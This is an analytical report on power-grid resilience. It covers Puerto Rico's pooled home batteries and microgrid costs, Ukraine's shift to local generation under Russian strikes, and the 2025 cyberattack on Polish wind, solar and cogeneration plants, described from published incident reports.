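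Those batteries could in theory deliver 500 megawatts. Kunkel (2025), in *Puerto Rico's virtual power plant contributes to grid reliability during summer peak*, found that LUMA dispatched them 49 times between June and October 2025 and got an average of 33 megawatts. One dispatch in July drew about 48 megawatts from some 70,000 batteries, according to Utility Dive's *Booming solar and storage are propping up Puerto Rico’s grid this summer*. Much of the shortfall arises because automatically enrolled customers shared only 20% of their capacity by default and kept the rest in reserve. If all 81,104 batteries were average-sized and discharged 20% of their capacity over four hours, they would deliver about 68 megawatts. Opt-outs and partly charged batteries may explain the remaining difference.

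The pool has grown since. In June 2026 the Puerto Rico Energy Bureau's *Resolution and Order* (2026) raised the default share to 30%, which the aggregators expected to bring the total to more than 120 megawatts. That would cover only about a sixth of the generation shortfall, which the bureau put at 700 to 850 megawatts. By November the pool included nearly 115,000 households. LUMA told Aoun Angueira that the pool had prevented or reduced outages more than 60 times since 1 June, typically by running for about four hours.

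Sharing battery power with the grid leaves less for the owner's emergencies. Aoun Angueira interviewed a man in Cabo Rojo whose power went out in a storm just after his battery had discharged for the grid. He now opts out when the forecast is bad. The aggregators argued that starting an outage with a 70% charge instead of 80% makes little difference, and for most outages they are probably right. A home that uses half a kilowatt for a refrigerator, lights and fans would last 23 hours instead of 27, and the panels can recharge the battery in the morning. The difference would matter more over several days with little sun.

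The batteries also provide a different kind of protection when pooled, because the pool works only if the main grid, the communication links and the aggregators' software are all running, whereas a home that has disconnected from the street can operate independently of its neighbours.

### What microgrids cost and how much they cover

Redwood Coast cost more than $11.6 million to build, or roughly $35,000 per kilowatt of its customers' combined peak demand of about 330 kilowatts. That cost includes research and first-of-a-kind work, and the solar panels and battery are much larger than the customers need because the project sells power in the wholesale market. Zoellick and colleagues expected revenues over 25 years to cover 43% of the costs. More recent market prices could reduce that to 20%.

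Counting the value of avoided outages raises the original 43% to 60%. For a similar microgrid serving a medium-sized hospital, the benefits slightly exceed the costs, at a ratio of 1.1. This supports building microgrids around critical loads first, but a lower electricity price or a run of years with fewer outages would erase the thin margin.

Military projects are larger. The Department of Defense's *Energy Resilience and Conservation Investment Program* (2025) lists 14 energy and water resilience projects for fiscal 2026, totaling $684 million. Power generation and a microgrid cost $25 million at Travis Air Force Base in California and $147 million at the Marine air station at Iwakuni in Japan. The Borrego Springs microgrid had cost $30 million by about 2020, according to Borrego Experience's *$4.5 million federal grant looks to upgrade Borrego Springs microgrid*, but other companies own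 the solar plants it relies on.

Pooling batteries that people have already bought is much cheaper for the utility. LUMA pays the aggregators $1.25 per kilowatt-hour, three times the residential price. If each of the 49 events in 2025 lasted four hours, the payments came to about $8 million for the season. Battery owners had paid for most of the equipment, and households that could not afford a battery still lost power when the grid failed.

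US microgrids had about 4.4 gigawatts of capacity at the start of 2023, according to an Energy Department inventory, or about 0.6% of the country's peak demand of around 750 gigawatts. Today's microgrids would hardly reduce the load-hours lost in a national blackout, so their value in one depends on how many hospitals and waterworks have them.

### Storms and deliberate attacks

Unlike a storm, an attacker can choose when to strike and return to hit whatever survived. An attacker could wait for a dark week in winter, when the example site has its shortest endurance, and then target the fuel deliveries or the generator. Losing the generator would cut the site's endurance from 8.6 days to 2.9, or to 1.4 if the battery was also half empty.

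Exercises are also less severe than attacks. Lincoln Laboratory's staff visit a base several times before cutting the power, and the base can repair problems they find. The surrounding grid stays up, so the base can end the test if something dangerous happens, and fuel suppliers outside the fence are working normally. Failures in these exercises are stronger evidence than successes, because a computer room that overheats on a day everybody has prepared for would probably overheat in an attack.

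Resilience to attacks on the controls has been tested much less. Some of the exercises include a scripted cyberattack, and the Air Force has held the Defense Department's first exercise on control-system resilience, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, according to the 104th Fighter Wing's *Air Force demonstrates defense wide leadership through energy resilience*. The department aimed to hold five black-start exercises but only two on cyber resilience in the two years to September 2025, according to *Improve Resilience of DoD Installations*. MeriTalk reports that an Inspector General's audit of five Air Force installations found that staff shortages and poor communication had left some high-risk cyber vulnerabilities unresolved.

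The Redwood Coast microgrid's mobile internet link has failed repeatedly, interrupting its trading in the power market, but none of its eleven failed separations from the grid came from a lost internet connection. An attacker who only cut its communications would probably not stop it from islanding, but one who got in through the link might, because engineers use it to change settings remotely. There is hardly any public evidence of how a microgrid performs when someone is trying to shut it down, except in Ukraine, where cities have begun to build their own power islands under bombardment.

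## Ukraine since 2022: missile and drone strikes and the turn to local generation

Ukrainian cities turned to local generation because Russia kept destroying the large plants and substations that supplied them. Ukraine's energy ministry counted 4,500 attacks on energy infrastructure in 2025 alone, involving 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones, according to the IEA. No other grid has faced comparable attacks, so Ukraine offers the best evidence on whether dispersed generation withstands a determined attacker, but that evidence is hard to interpret, partly because the targets kept changing.

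### From fuel depots to city heating

In the first months of the invasion, Russia mainly struck refineries and oil depots. Its army also captured or fought around large thermal power stations in the east. Three of them, Luhansk, Vuhlehirska and Myronivska, had a combined capacity of 5,325 megawatts, according to DIXI Group.

From October 2022 to March 2023, missiles and drones hit substations and other grid nodes in many regions at once. These strikes broke up the grid on 23 November 2022. Large waves became less frequent in 2023, but the destruction of the Kakhovka dam that June deprived nearby power plants of cooling water and several cities of part of their supply.

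In March 2024 Russia shifted its strikes to thermal and hydroelectric plants, and its strikes that year destroyed or damaged about 10 gigawatts of capacity. These plants matter more than their size suggests because operators can raise and lower their output quickly. Without them, a grid can produce enough energy over a day and still run short every evening. Some of the thermal plants are cogeneration plants, so a strike on one can cut off a city's heat as well as its electricity.

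Gas fields and pipelines became the main target in early 2025. DIXI Group suggests this was because the power system had kept working despite the earlier strikes and Ukraine's gas stores were depleted. From October 2025 Russia combined its earlier approaches, hitting gas production, substations and city cogeneration plants together during the heating season. Russia also struck repaired plants again. In September 2025, 19 drones severely damaged the Trypilska power station near Kyiv, which had been destroyed in spring 2024 and recently rebuilt, according to the IEA's *Ukraine's energy security* (autumn 2025).

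The strikes have continued into the current winter. UkraineWorld's *Ukraine's Winter 2026* reported that an attack in late August 2026 had damaged Kherson's thermal plant badly enough that it could affect the city's heating. On 18 October President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russia had targeted electricity, oil and gas facilities 76 times in the week after Donald Trump announced an "energy ceasefire". Attacks the following night cut power to at least 550,000 families, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*. In mid-November, *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity* (Singh, 2026) described continuing strikes on power plants, substations and transmission lines that also threatened heating and water.

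Ukraine says it has intercepted a document showing that Russia plans to cripple the grid with ballistic missiles and jet-powered drones, according to The Irish Times' *Russia plans most powerful blow yet to freeze Ukraine this winter* (2026). Even if the document is unreliable, jet-powered drones are harder for Ukraine's small mobile air defence units to shoot down. Popova (2026), in *The winter war*, reports that these units shoot down 95% to 99% of ordinary attack drones but at most 40% to 60% of the jet-powered ones.

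### Capacity against demand

DIXI Group has estimated Ukraine's available generating capacity at several points in the war. These are its figures in gigawatts, leaving out wind and solar power:

| | Before 2022 | April 2023 | May 2024 | May 2025 | October 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 13.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Thermal and cogeneration | 17.1 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
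| Hydroelectric | 6.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 37.5 | 18.4 | 13.7 | 16.3 | 12.2 | 11.5 |

The IEA gives similar totals, although its low point for spring 2024 is 12 gigawatts. Nuclear capacity fell because of the occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant. Strikes and fighting caused most of the other losses, and repairs only partly offset them. Thermal capacity rose by 2.2 gigawatts between May 2024 and May 2025, but all of that gain was gone by October.

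Winter demand peaked at 18 gigawatts in 2023–24 and at 16.5 in the milder winter that followed. Before the 2025–26 heating season, the energy ministry expected to have 17.6 gigawatts available, which would have been just about enough. By mid-January 2026, the country had roughly 11 gigawatts to meet a demand of 18. Outages in 2025 had left households without power for 1,951 hours, more than a fifth of the year.

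Even so, the grid as a whole did not collapse that winter (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann 2026, *Lessons from last winter*). Operators kept it running by cutting customers off in turn. By the measures of an attack used earlier, Ukraine suffered a long outage of moderate depth instead of a short, total one.

### How a damaged substation strands a power station

Two-thirds of the capacity that remained in January 2026 was nuclear. Russia has not bombed the working reactors as it has the thermal plants, but their output still has to pass through substations.

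A nuclear station that produces 2,000 megawatts might feed the grid through three transformers, each able to carry 1,000. The station can lose one transformer and still deliver its full output. If an attack destroys two, only 1,000 megawatts can reach the grid, and the operators have to reduce the reactors' output even though nothing is wrong with them.

In reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency, DIXI Group counted 12 mentions of reduced output at Ukrainian nuclear plants in 2025, up from three in 2024.

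Western Ukraine often has more generation than it needs while the east and south run short, and damaged lines and substations limit how much power can move between the regions. More than 500,000 customers in and around Kyiv lost power after an attack on 9 January 2026 damaged high-voltage substations.

A region's shortage therefore depends on what it can produce and what it can still bring in. If $G$ is local generation, $K$ is the capacity of the surviving lines into the region and $D$ is its demand, the unmet share is at least

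$$d = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{G+K}{D}\right)$$

Suppose a region needs 1,000 megawatts, produces 100 and can import 400 over its remaining lines, so half of its demand goes unmet. Another 100 megawatts of local gas engines would reduce the shortage to 40% of demand. A new 1,000-megawatt plant on the far side of the damaged lines would not reduce it.

Working plants can be stranded when the network cannot carry their power, and this is a better argument for local generation than the size of the plants alone. DIXI Group recommends that planners measure "regional adequacy", meaning how much of a region's load local plants could serve when the network cannot bring in enough power. National capacity figures do not show this because they count every working megawatt, including stranded capacity.

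### How much local generation Ukraine has built

Energy ministry figures for February 2026, which DIXI Group mapped by region, add up to about 1,400 megawatts of distributed generation, or about 8% of demand in mid-January. Regional totals range from 1.5 to 145 megawatts.

It is unclear how much of this was running, since a generator can be delivered but not connected, or connected but not producing power. An earlier count in the IEA report separates some of these stages. A few months after the government approved a strategy for distributed generation, 32 cities had installed cogeneration units, another 83 plants had a grid connection, and 82 more had arrived but still needed installation.

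Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, the former head of Ukrenergo, gave a much lower figure in an interview reported in UNN's *Zhytomyr's energy independence is a myth*. He said that Ukraine had built only about 600 megawatts of new capacity against a deficit of about 7,000. The ministry's total may include older plants or units that were not yet operating, while Kudrytskyi may have counted only what Ukraine built in preparation for the winter. Neither figure comes with enough detail to show whether this explains the gap. Even by the ministry's figure, local generation could cover only a fifth of a 7,000-megawatt deficit.

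The 1,400 megawatts are still useful. If they all ran continuously, they would supply 1.9 load-hours a day at January's demand, compared with about 9.3 a day lost to the 7-gigawatt shortage.

Solar power and batteries add less in winter than their rated capacity suggests. The IEA estimates that Ukraine has installed 1.5 gigawatts of rooftop solar since the invasion began. If each kilowatt of panels produced 0.4 kilowatt-hours on a dark day, the yield assumed earlier for the example in northern California, Ukraine's new rooftop panels would average 25 megawatts in total. Ukraine is further north, so the actual output could be lower.

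The energy company DTEK has also built batteries at six sites that can together supply 200 megawatts for two hours. Those 400 megawatt-hours would cover January's shortage for less than four minutes, so the batteries are more useful for steadying frequency and getting through short peaks.

Progress remained slow in 2026. Helme (2026), in *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system*, reported at the start of September that Ukraine's winter resilience plans were 47% complete, with a 300-megawatt power gap. The gap is presumably what the plans still lacked, since estimates of the national shortage are several times larger.

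### The case for dispersal, and what the 7% figure shows

The IEA reports that attacks have damaged or destroyed more than half of Ukraine's centralised generating capacity but only 7% of its distributed capacity, which supports the case for local generation.

A difference seems likely because small units are harder to find, especially recent ones that do not appear on old maps, and a hit on one removes little capacity. In Kyiv region, which surrounds the capital but has a separate administration, 51 small facilities have a combined capacity of 110 megawatts, an average of about 2.2 each. A single 300-megawatt unit at a thermal plant has the capacity of about 140 of them. Owners can also replace a damaged battery or solar panel without shutting down the rest of the site.

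But the comparison does not show what would happen if Russia concentrated on small plants. An attacker with a limited number of missiles has good reason to hit large targets first, so small plants may have been safer partly because there were still large plants to attack.

The comparison is also skewed because many of the small units are new and have been exposed to fewer months of attacks. Suppose every plant faced the same monthly risk, high enough to damage half of the plants that had been there for all 47 months from the start of the invasion to January 2026. Damage would then have affected 16% of plants that had been there for only a year and 7% of those that had been there for five months. The 7% matches the IEA's figure, even though this calculation gives small plants no advantage.

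The real average age is probably well above five months, because distributed generation also includes solar panels installed before the invasion, so age is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Location could also matter if owners have installed more small plants away from the front. The IEA gives no breakdown by age or region with which to test these explanations.

Russia's attacks on Ukraine's boiler houses suggest that small size and dispersal are not reliable protection. By the end of 2024, Russia had attacked more than 800 of these local heating facilities, as well as at least 18 cogeneration plants, according to the IEA. In autumn 2025, it began to target smaller power and heating plants near the front.

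Russia is also running out of large targets. Ukraine had 1.8 gigawatts of thermal and cogeneration capacity left in January 2026, not much more than the ministry's figure of 1.4 gigawatts for distributed generation. At 2.2 megawatts per site, the distributed capacity would be spread over roughly 640 sites. Russia launched about 50,000 drones in 2025, equivalent to about 78 for each of those sites.

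So the 7% will probably rise. Dispersal would still help, because Russia would need far more successful hits to remove the same amount of power, and each loss would affect fewer people. The advantage is large but depends on how cheap drones become and how many get through. The 7% figure is not evidence about cyberattacks.

### Kyiv and the limits of backup

Kyiv was slow to build local generation. Euromaidan Press' *Kyiv misses its deadline as Zhytomyr shows how to outlast Russian strikes* reports that the city promised 100 megawatts of cogeneration for the winter of 2025–26, ordered 15 units totaling 60 megawatts, and missed its December deadline for them. In early February, Mayor Vitali Klitschko said that five small cogeneration plants had started up and that the city had 15 units in all, according to prm.ua's *Why cogeneration is not an alternative to centralized heat and electricity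 supply* (2026).

Klitschko put the city's winter demand at almost 2,000 megawatts, so the new units would have covered about 3% of it even with all 60 megawatts running. UNN quotes Kudrytskyi as saying that Kyiv meets about 2% of its needs with its own generation, a figure that evidently excludes the large cogeneration plants.

The city had made more progress with backup for its heating system. DIXI Group reports that the city had 136 backup generators, 15 cogeneration units and 69 mobile boilers before the winter. These kept the system mostly working through power cuts. But three large cogeneration plants provide 47% of the city's installed heating capacity, and Russia hit them directly.

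The backup could not replace them because it was not designed to. When the grid fails, a generator can keep a boiler house's pumps and controls running, which helps if the boilers still work and have gas. It cannot replace the heat from a wrecked plant. A mobile boiler produces heat, but usually only for a building or a small group of buildings, and someone has to connect it to the pipes.

In January, strikes left more than 5,500 residential buildings in Kyiv without heat. Repairs had restored heat to all but about 200 of them by 2 February. The next day another large attack hit power and cogeneration plants in Ukraine's major cities.

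Klitschko argues that cogeneration cannot replace the central system that Soviet planners built the city around. Cogeneration units cost roughly $1 million per megawatt before installation, so matching Kyiv's winter demand would cost about $2 billion. He is defending his own administration's record, but he is probably right that the city could not have replaced the whole system in time. But that is a weak excuse for the missed deadline, because the 60 megawatts were meant mainly for critical infrastructure.

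### Kharkiv, Vinnytsia and other cities

Kharkiv managed better that winter despite being close to the front, and the IEA describes it as better prepared than Kyiv. When its central heating systems failed, it used heat pumps, cogeneration units and mobile boilers to keep homes warm.

Kharkiv's advantage was much smaller in electricity than in heating. Kudrytskyi says Kharkiv's own generation covers about 8% of its needs, and he sees little point in comparing the two cities' preparations when both figures are so low. That is reasonable for electricity alone, because either city would have to disconnect more than nine-tenths of its demand to run as an island. But a few megawatts in the right places can keep a heating network circulating, so small differences in electrical capacity can matter a great deal to residents. Russia also attacked the two cities differently, so preparation may not be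 the only reason for the difference.

Cherkasy can reportedly meet about a fifth of its demand from local sources, and Mykolaiv can cover 65% of its critical infrastructure. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a city might run all of its waterworks and hospitals on 5% of its normal electricity supply. Mykolaiv could therefore have the higher percentage with less local generation for its size. Coverage of critical load is the more useful number for an island formed in an emergency, as long as the city can disconnect everything else.

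The five microgrids in the Vinnytsia region are closer to true islands. The local utility and a small hydropower operator set them up together, and the IEA reports that they can supply neighbouring settlements during a complete blackout. Hydropower suits this because its generators spin and need no fuel deliveries. The IEA does not report how long the microgrids have run alone or how many people they serve.

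In Khmelnytskyi, in western Ukraine, the city's 15 cogeneration plants covered the heating utility's own electricity needs, according to Pankratova (2024) in *The authorities built their own network of small generation in Khmelnytskyi*. The plants produced about 21 million kilowatt-hours in a year, of which the utility used 15 million and sold the rest. Pankratova also reported that they allowed the utility to supply the whole city with electricity, but their average output was 2.4 megawatts, which is far too little for a city.

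### The Zhytomyr dispute

Zhytomyr, a city of about 265,000 people west of Kyiv, has become the best-known example of local resilience. Euromaidan Press reports that the city kept power longer than Kyiv after drone strikes on 11 January 2026, and credits distributed generation with preventing a citywide blackout. The outlet contrasts years of steady work in Zhytomyr with broken promises in the capital.

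Kudrytskyi calls this independence a myth. He told the Ukrainian Crisis Media Center that Zhytomyr would have no electricity if it separated from the main grid and relied on its own generation. According to UNN, he put the city's demand at 250 to 300 megawatts and its cogeneration at "only a few megawatts". He also said that the city had kept power during past blackouts because the local operator ignored Ukrenergo's order to disconnect customers, at the expense of other cities.

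By August 2025, the Zhytomyr region had 13 cogeneration units with a combined capacity of 5 megawatts, but only six of them were in the city of Zhytomyr. A private company had added another 11.5 megawatts at five sites. The city therefore had at most 16.5 megawatts from these sources, and probably less.

Kudrytskyi's figure for demand looks too high. Zhytomyr City Council's *Муніципальний енергетичний план Житомирської міської територіальної громади на період до 2030 року* (2025), the city's energy plan to 2030, puts electricity use at 254,026 megawatt-hours in 2021, excluding industry and business. It estimates that industry and business account for 54.5% of the total. Average demand was therefore about

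$$\frac{254{,}026}{(1 - 0.545) \times 8{,}760} \approx 64 \text{ megawatts}$$

A winter peak would be higher than the average, perhaps twice as high, but it would have to be four times as high to reach Kudrytskyi's range. He may have meant a larger area than the city. The plan's estimate also has weaknesses, because the industry share comes from limited data for 2020 and the distribution company stopped giving the council detailed figures.

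On either estimate, Kudrytskyi is right that the city could not run normally by itself. With all 16.5 megawatts available, it could meet about a quarter of average demand on the council's figures and about 6% on Kudrytskyi's. If the city separated from the grid without first disconnecting most of its customers, the frequency would collapse within a second or so. The lights therefore probably stayed on across the city in January because it was still receiving power from the main grid, not because of distributed generation.

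The allegation about the disconnection order is plausible but unproven. Kudrytskyi ran Ukrenergo until September 2024, so he was in a position to know about such an incident, but he also has an interest in defending the company's decisions. UNN's report includes no date or document. If the story is true, it counts against Zhytomyr as a model, because when the grid is short of power, one city's refusal to disconnect 64 megawatts forces others to lose 64 megawatts more.

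A direct reply from the city is hard to find. In June 2024, before Kudrytskyi's interview, Mayor Serhii Sukhomlin explained in NikVesti's *Everything is fine, there is light* how Zhytomyr had avoided long blackouts. Deputy Mayor Serhiy Kondratyuk has credited cooperation between the council, utility managers and technical staff. Neither explanation addresses the order. The accusation is mainly against the local grid operator, and according to the council's plan, the city has no control over the electricity sector.

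Praise for Zhytomyr is better supported when it concerns the city's lower consumption and better-prepared utilities. The city has halved its gas use in a decade, to less than 50 million cubic metres a year. New pipes helped the water utility cut its electricity use by 27%. Ukrainian Energy's *New ideas and priority areas of the Zhytomyr community* (2024) describes how city specialists drew up plans and sought grants and loans to carry them out.

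According to the Zhytomyr City Council plan, water and sewerage used 2.6% of the energy in the sectors it covers. If nearly all of that was electricity, the average load was about 4 megawatts. The region's 5 megawatts of cogeneration is almost certainly too little to keep the city lit, but units of that total size could keep its water running.

Zhytomyr's heating is also more dispersed than Kyiv's. It comes from 51 boiler houses, so losing an average one would remove about 2% of total capacity. This makes it harder to cut off the city's heat with a few missiles, but all 51 boiler houses burn natural gas.

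### The gas supply behind the engines

Ukraine's new cogeneration units mostly run on gas, so hundreds of separate generators can depend on the same fuel supply. Attacks on gas infrastructure cut gas production by 40% in early 2025. Ukraine restored production over the summer, but strikes on 3 and 4 October took almost 60% of it offline, according to the IEA. Another attack followed on 16 October.

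Gas engines can keep running for a time after gas production is lost, because gas, unlike electricity, can be stored underground for months, and Ukraine can also import it from its neighbours. The country had about 13 billion cubic metres in storage by mid-October 2025, some of which must stay there to maintain pressure. After the October attacks, the IEA expected Ukraine to need at least 4.4 billion cubic metres of additional imports before March.

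More local generation would add to that need. A gas engine that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns about a quarter of a cubic metre of gas per kilowatt-hour. If all of the ministry's 1,400 megawatts were gas engines running continuously for 150 days, they would burn about 1.3 billion cubic metres. Closing the 7-gigawatt shortage this way would take 6.3 billion cubic metres, almost half of the gas in storage that October.

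The net increase would be smaller because cogeneration units also produce heat that boilers would otherwise have to supply. Even so, a city that replaces its grid supply with gas engines depends on gas pipelines and imports instead of substations. This is worthwhile when substations are under heavier attack than gas infrastructure, but Russia has already shown that it can change targets.

Critical sites can reduce this dependence by using more than one kind of energy. Hospitals have added solar panels partly because diesel is expensive to store and deliveries can fail. An EU-backed fund helped install them at 83 hospitals.

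### When restored power no longer restores service

For much of the year, a building that loses heating for three days gets cold and then warms up again when service returns. In severe frost, water freezes in the pipes and bursts them, and the heating cannot resume until the pipes are repaired, even if the electricity is back.

This happened in Kyiv in the winter of 2025–26, although the scale is unconfirmed. After an attack on 20 January, the three districts on the city's left bank lost all water supply, while the right bank only lost pressure. By February, DIXI Group reports, pipes had frozen and begun to burst in some buildings where nobody had drained them in time. Full repairs had to wait until temperatures rose above freezing.

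A simple model shows why cold weather leaves so little time. If a building starts at temperature $T_0$ and the air outside is at $T_{out}$, both in degrees Celsius, the time until the inside reaches freezing is roughly

$$t = \tau \ln\left(\frac{T_0 - T_{out}}{-T_{out}}\right)$$

where $\tau$ describes how slowly the building loses heat. Take a building that starts at 20°C, with $\tau$ set at 60 hours for illustration. With −5°C outside, it reaches freezing after about 97 hours. At −15°C, it takes only 51. A repair that takes three days would save the building in the milder weather and come almost a day too late in the colder weather. Pipes in stairwells and outer walls would freeze sooner.

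Draining the pipes before they freeze can prevent the damage, but it takes skilled workers. If one team could drain six buildings a day, draining 5,500 buildings in two days would take about 460 teams, many of which would also be needed for repairs elsewhere.

Backup equipment also becomes less reliable when cities need it most. In extreme cold, diesel can gel and batteries lose part of their charge. Shops in Kyiv had to run generators around the clock, although manufacturers had designed them for 8 to 12 hours of continuous use. DIXI Group adds that a generator's output can fall to 70% of its rating at −10°C, but this figure comes from equipment suppliers and probably varies a good deal between models.

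A 60-hour power cut leaves a building with a similar amount of unserved energy to a 50-hour one, but the extra ten hours may be enough to freeze the pipes and leave the building without heating for the rest of the winter. A small island that keeps water and heating pumps running can prevent this if it starts before the pipes freeze and a heat source still works. Zhytomyr's energy plan lists the freezing of the heating network during long power cuts as a threat, even though the city has 51 boiler houses.

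## How many small generators can share one weakness

Ukraine has dispersed its power, heating and water systems to limit the damage from missiles and drones. *Testing Europe's Resolve* (2026), a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, describes cyberattacks on energy infrastructure as the most credible threat to the rest of Europe this winter. Dispersal may protect much less against cyberattacks, because an intruder who learns how to disable one controller may be able to disable every identical one they can reach.

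Scattered sites often share more than hardware. One maintenance firm may use the same password at dozens of them, and one cloud service may collect their data and send them commands.

### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

If an attack has a 10% chance of disabling each of 30 sites, independently of the others, it disables three on average. The chance that it disables all 30 is $0.1^{30}$, or $10^{-30}$, which is effectively zero.

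Now suppose there is also a probability $c$ that all the sites share a flaw the attacker can exploit. With $n$ sites that each fail separately with probability $p$, the chance of losing everything becomes

$$P = c + (1-c)\,p^n$$

If $c$ is 5%, $P$ is also about 5%. Building 300 sites instead of 30 makes the second term even smaller but leaves the first at 5%, so more sites of the same kind give no further protection against a total loss.

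The average loss is a weak sign of this risk, since it rises only from 3 sites to 4.35. If the chance of separate failures were lower, at 5.3%, the average would return to three sites, but the chance of losing all 30 would still be 5%. Ordinary failure records are therefore a poor guide to $c$, and the 5% here is only an assumption.

Buying from several manufacturers makes a total loss less likely but a partial one more likely. Suppose three manufacturers supply ten sites each, and each has an independent 5% chance of an exploitable flaw. The chance that all three have one is about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one does is 14%. The average loss from shared flaws is 1.5 sites, the same as with a single manufacturer. Buying from several is therefore worthwhile only if the grid can lose a third of the sites without blacking out.

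### Thirty farms in one day

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a cogeneration plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. The main account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyberattack response teams. It compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

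Every farm had the same make of firewall, which also let engineers connect from outside with just a password. Some of these devices had known security flaws for long periods. The attackers erased the devices afterwards, so investigators could not establish how the attackers first got in. CERT Polska notes that the industry commonly reuses accounts and passwords at many sites. It is plausible but unproven that one stolen password could have given access to many farms.

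The evidence is much stronger for the equipment behind the firewalls, where many devices still had their default passwords. The attackers disabled the controllers that pass measurements and commands between each farm and the company running the local distribution grid, as well as communication converters at every farm. They also wiped some of the computers that display a substation's status and, in two cases, disabled protective relays. SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid* quotes Phil Tonkin of Dragos, which helped with the response, as saying that some devices were too badly damaged to repair on site.

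The controllers came from two manufacturers. Having two makes did not help, because the installers had left default passwords on both.

Some of the display computers had a different administrator password from the others. The attackers tried to guess it, failed, and left those computers undamaged. There were few cases, but they are unusually direct evidence that removing one shared weakness can stop an attack that succeeds elsewhere.

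At least part of the destruction was automated. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* argues that standard configurations let attackers repeat the same steps at many small sites. It adds that these sites tend to have tight budgets and need a lot of remote access, and that many are too small to fall under the security rules written for larger plants.

The large cogeneration plant was better defended. Intruders were stealing information from its network as early as spring 2025, although CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the December attackers. On 29 December the attackers tried to spread a file-destroying program across the plant's computers, but the plant's security software blocked it. The security firm ESET said its product stopped the program at a Polish energy company that day, and found that the attackers had modified the program twice and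 tried again. A big plant can afford this kind of monitoring more easily than 30 small farms can, which is one security advantage of centralised generation.

### The plant attacked through a wind farm

A second cogeneration plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, was under attack that morning. Its staff initially blamed maintenance contractors. The investigation took more than three months, and the public learned of the attack only in August 2026, from CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

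The attackers reached this plant from one of the wind farms. Both sites used a private mobile data network that the distribution company ran for equipment in the field. The network's settings allowed any device to contact any other. The attackers used the wind farm's mobile router to find a controller at the plant that still had its default password, and through it they reached the plant's control system.

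The attackers spent about a week exploring before they acted. At around 7 a.m. on 29 December, the plant's steam turbine and the system that treats its process water stopped. Staff began recovery work at about 7:30 and restored the controllers from backups. The attackers stayed connected until about 10:10. The plant was down only briefly, and its customers did not lose heat or electricity.

CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used a private mobile network in this way. It found the same settings were common in Poland and believes they are widespread in other countries too.

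This case involves a different danger from 30 copies of the same flaw. A wind farm too small to matter to the grid may still give an attacker a way into a plant that heats a town. Security rules that apply only above a certain generating capacity will not cover this risk, because a site's importance to an attacker also depends on what it connects to.

### Why the power stayed on, and how much was exposed

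The damaged controllers relayed information and commands, but the turbines and solar panels could keep producing power without them. SecurityWeek explains that most such equipment keeps running in its last known state when communications fail. The distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms as intended, according to a US government alert quoted by CyberScoop.

Losing remote control is more serious when the grid has more power than it needs. If demand had been low and the wind strong, the operators might have had to reduce the farms' output with no way to do it remotely. The two cases of disabled relays were also a hidden danger, because a short circuit at those sites could have damaged equipment before another device cut it off.

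CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to threaten the farms' output as well. The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland’s power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says* reports that Dragos could not tell whether the attackers had tried to send operating commands. Dragos thought the operation looked rushed, and that to cause outages the attackers would have needed more time to prepare software for each site.

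Dispersal may therefore have given some protection even here. The attackers could easily repeat the destruction of communication equipment from site to site, but they probably needed knowledge of each individual site to stop its generator on command. They explored the second cogeneration plant for about a week before they could stop its turbine. At that pace, one team would need more than half a year for 30 plants, although nearly identical wind farms would presumably take much less time each after the first.

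ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* estimates the affected capacity at 1.2 gigawatts, about 5% of Poland's power output. If nearly all of that was at the 30 farms, they averaged about 40 megawatts each. CERT Polska reports that losing all 30 at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid under the conditions at the time.

That is believable because Poland shares a frequency with the rest of continental Europe, whose operators keep enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. The exposed capacity was 40% of that reserve. If the farms were the same average size, an attacker would need to stop about 75 of them running at full output to use up the reserve. The attacker would need to stop more on an ordinary day, when wind and solar farms produce less than their maximum.

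Officials have described the possible harm differently. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* warned that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, whereas The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* refers to 500,000 people losing heat. Loss of heat fits better with what is known about the large cogeneration plant. Even that outcome is uncertain, because ESET found that the file-destroying program targeted ordinary computers and had no functions for industrial equipment.

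### Which Russian service was responsible?

Investigators and Western governments agree that the attackers were Russian but disagree about which intelligence service they worked for. With medium confidence, ESET attributes the file-destroying program to Sandworm, the military intelligence unit behind the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine. Dragos has moderate confidence that the attackers were Electrum, its name for a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

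CERT Polska found that the servers and hijacked routers used in the attack largely matched those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. In July 2026 the UK government and EU member states blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Britain treats Static Tundra as another name for Centre 16, according to the political magazine Holyrood. The EU's statement, *Cyber / Russia* (EEAS), accuses the centre of sabotaging Polish infrastructure, including cogeneration plants.

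The case for Sandworm relies mainly on similarities in how the program worked and how the attackers spread it. CERT Polska saw these similarities too but considered them too general to settle the matter. ESET accepts that another group may have broken in and then handed access to Sandworm, as happened with some Ukrainian targets in 2025. But the equipment linked to Static Tundra also helped deliver the program, so a handover would have required the two groups to share that equipment.

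The FSB is therefore the better-supported answer, and the governments may have unpublished intelligence. ESET still attributed the program to Sandworm in a report covering the period to March 2026, according to *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę* (2026), a Polish news article published a month before the governments' announcement.

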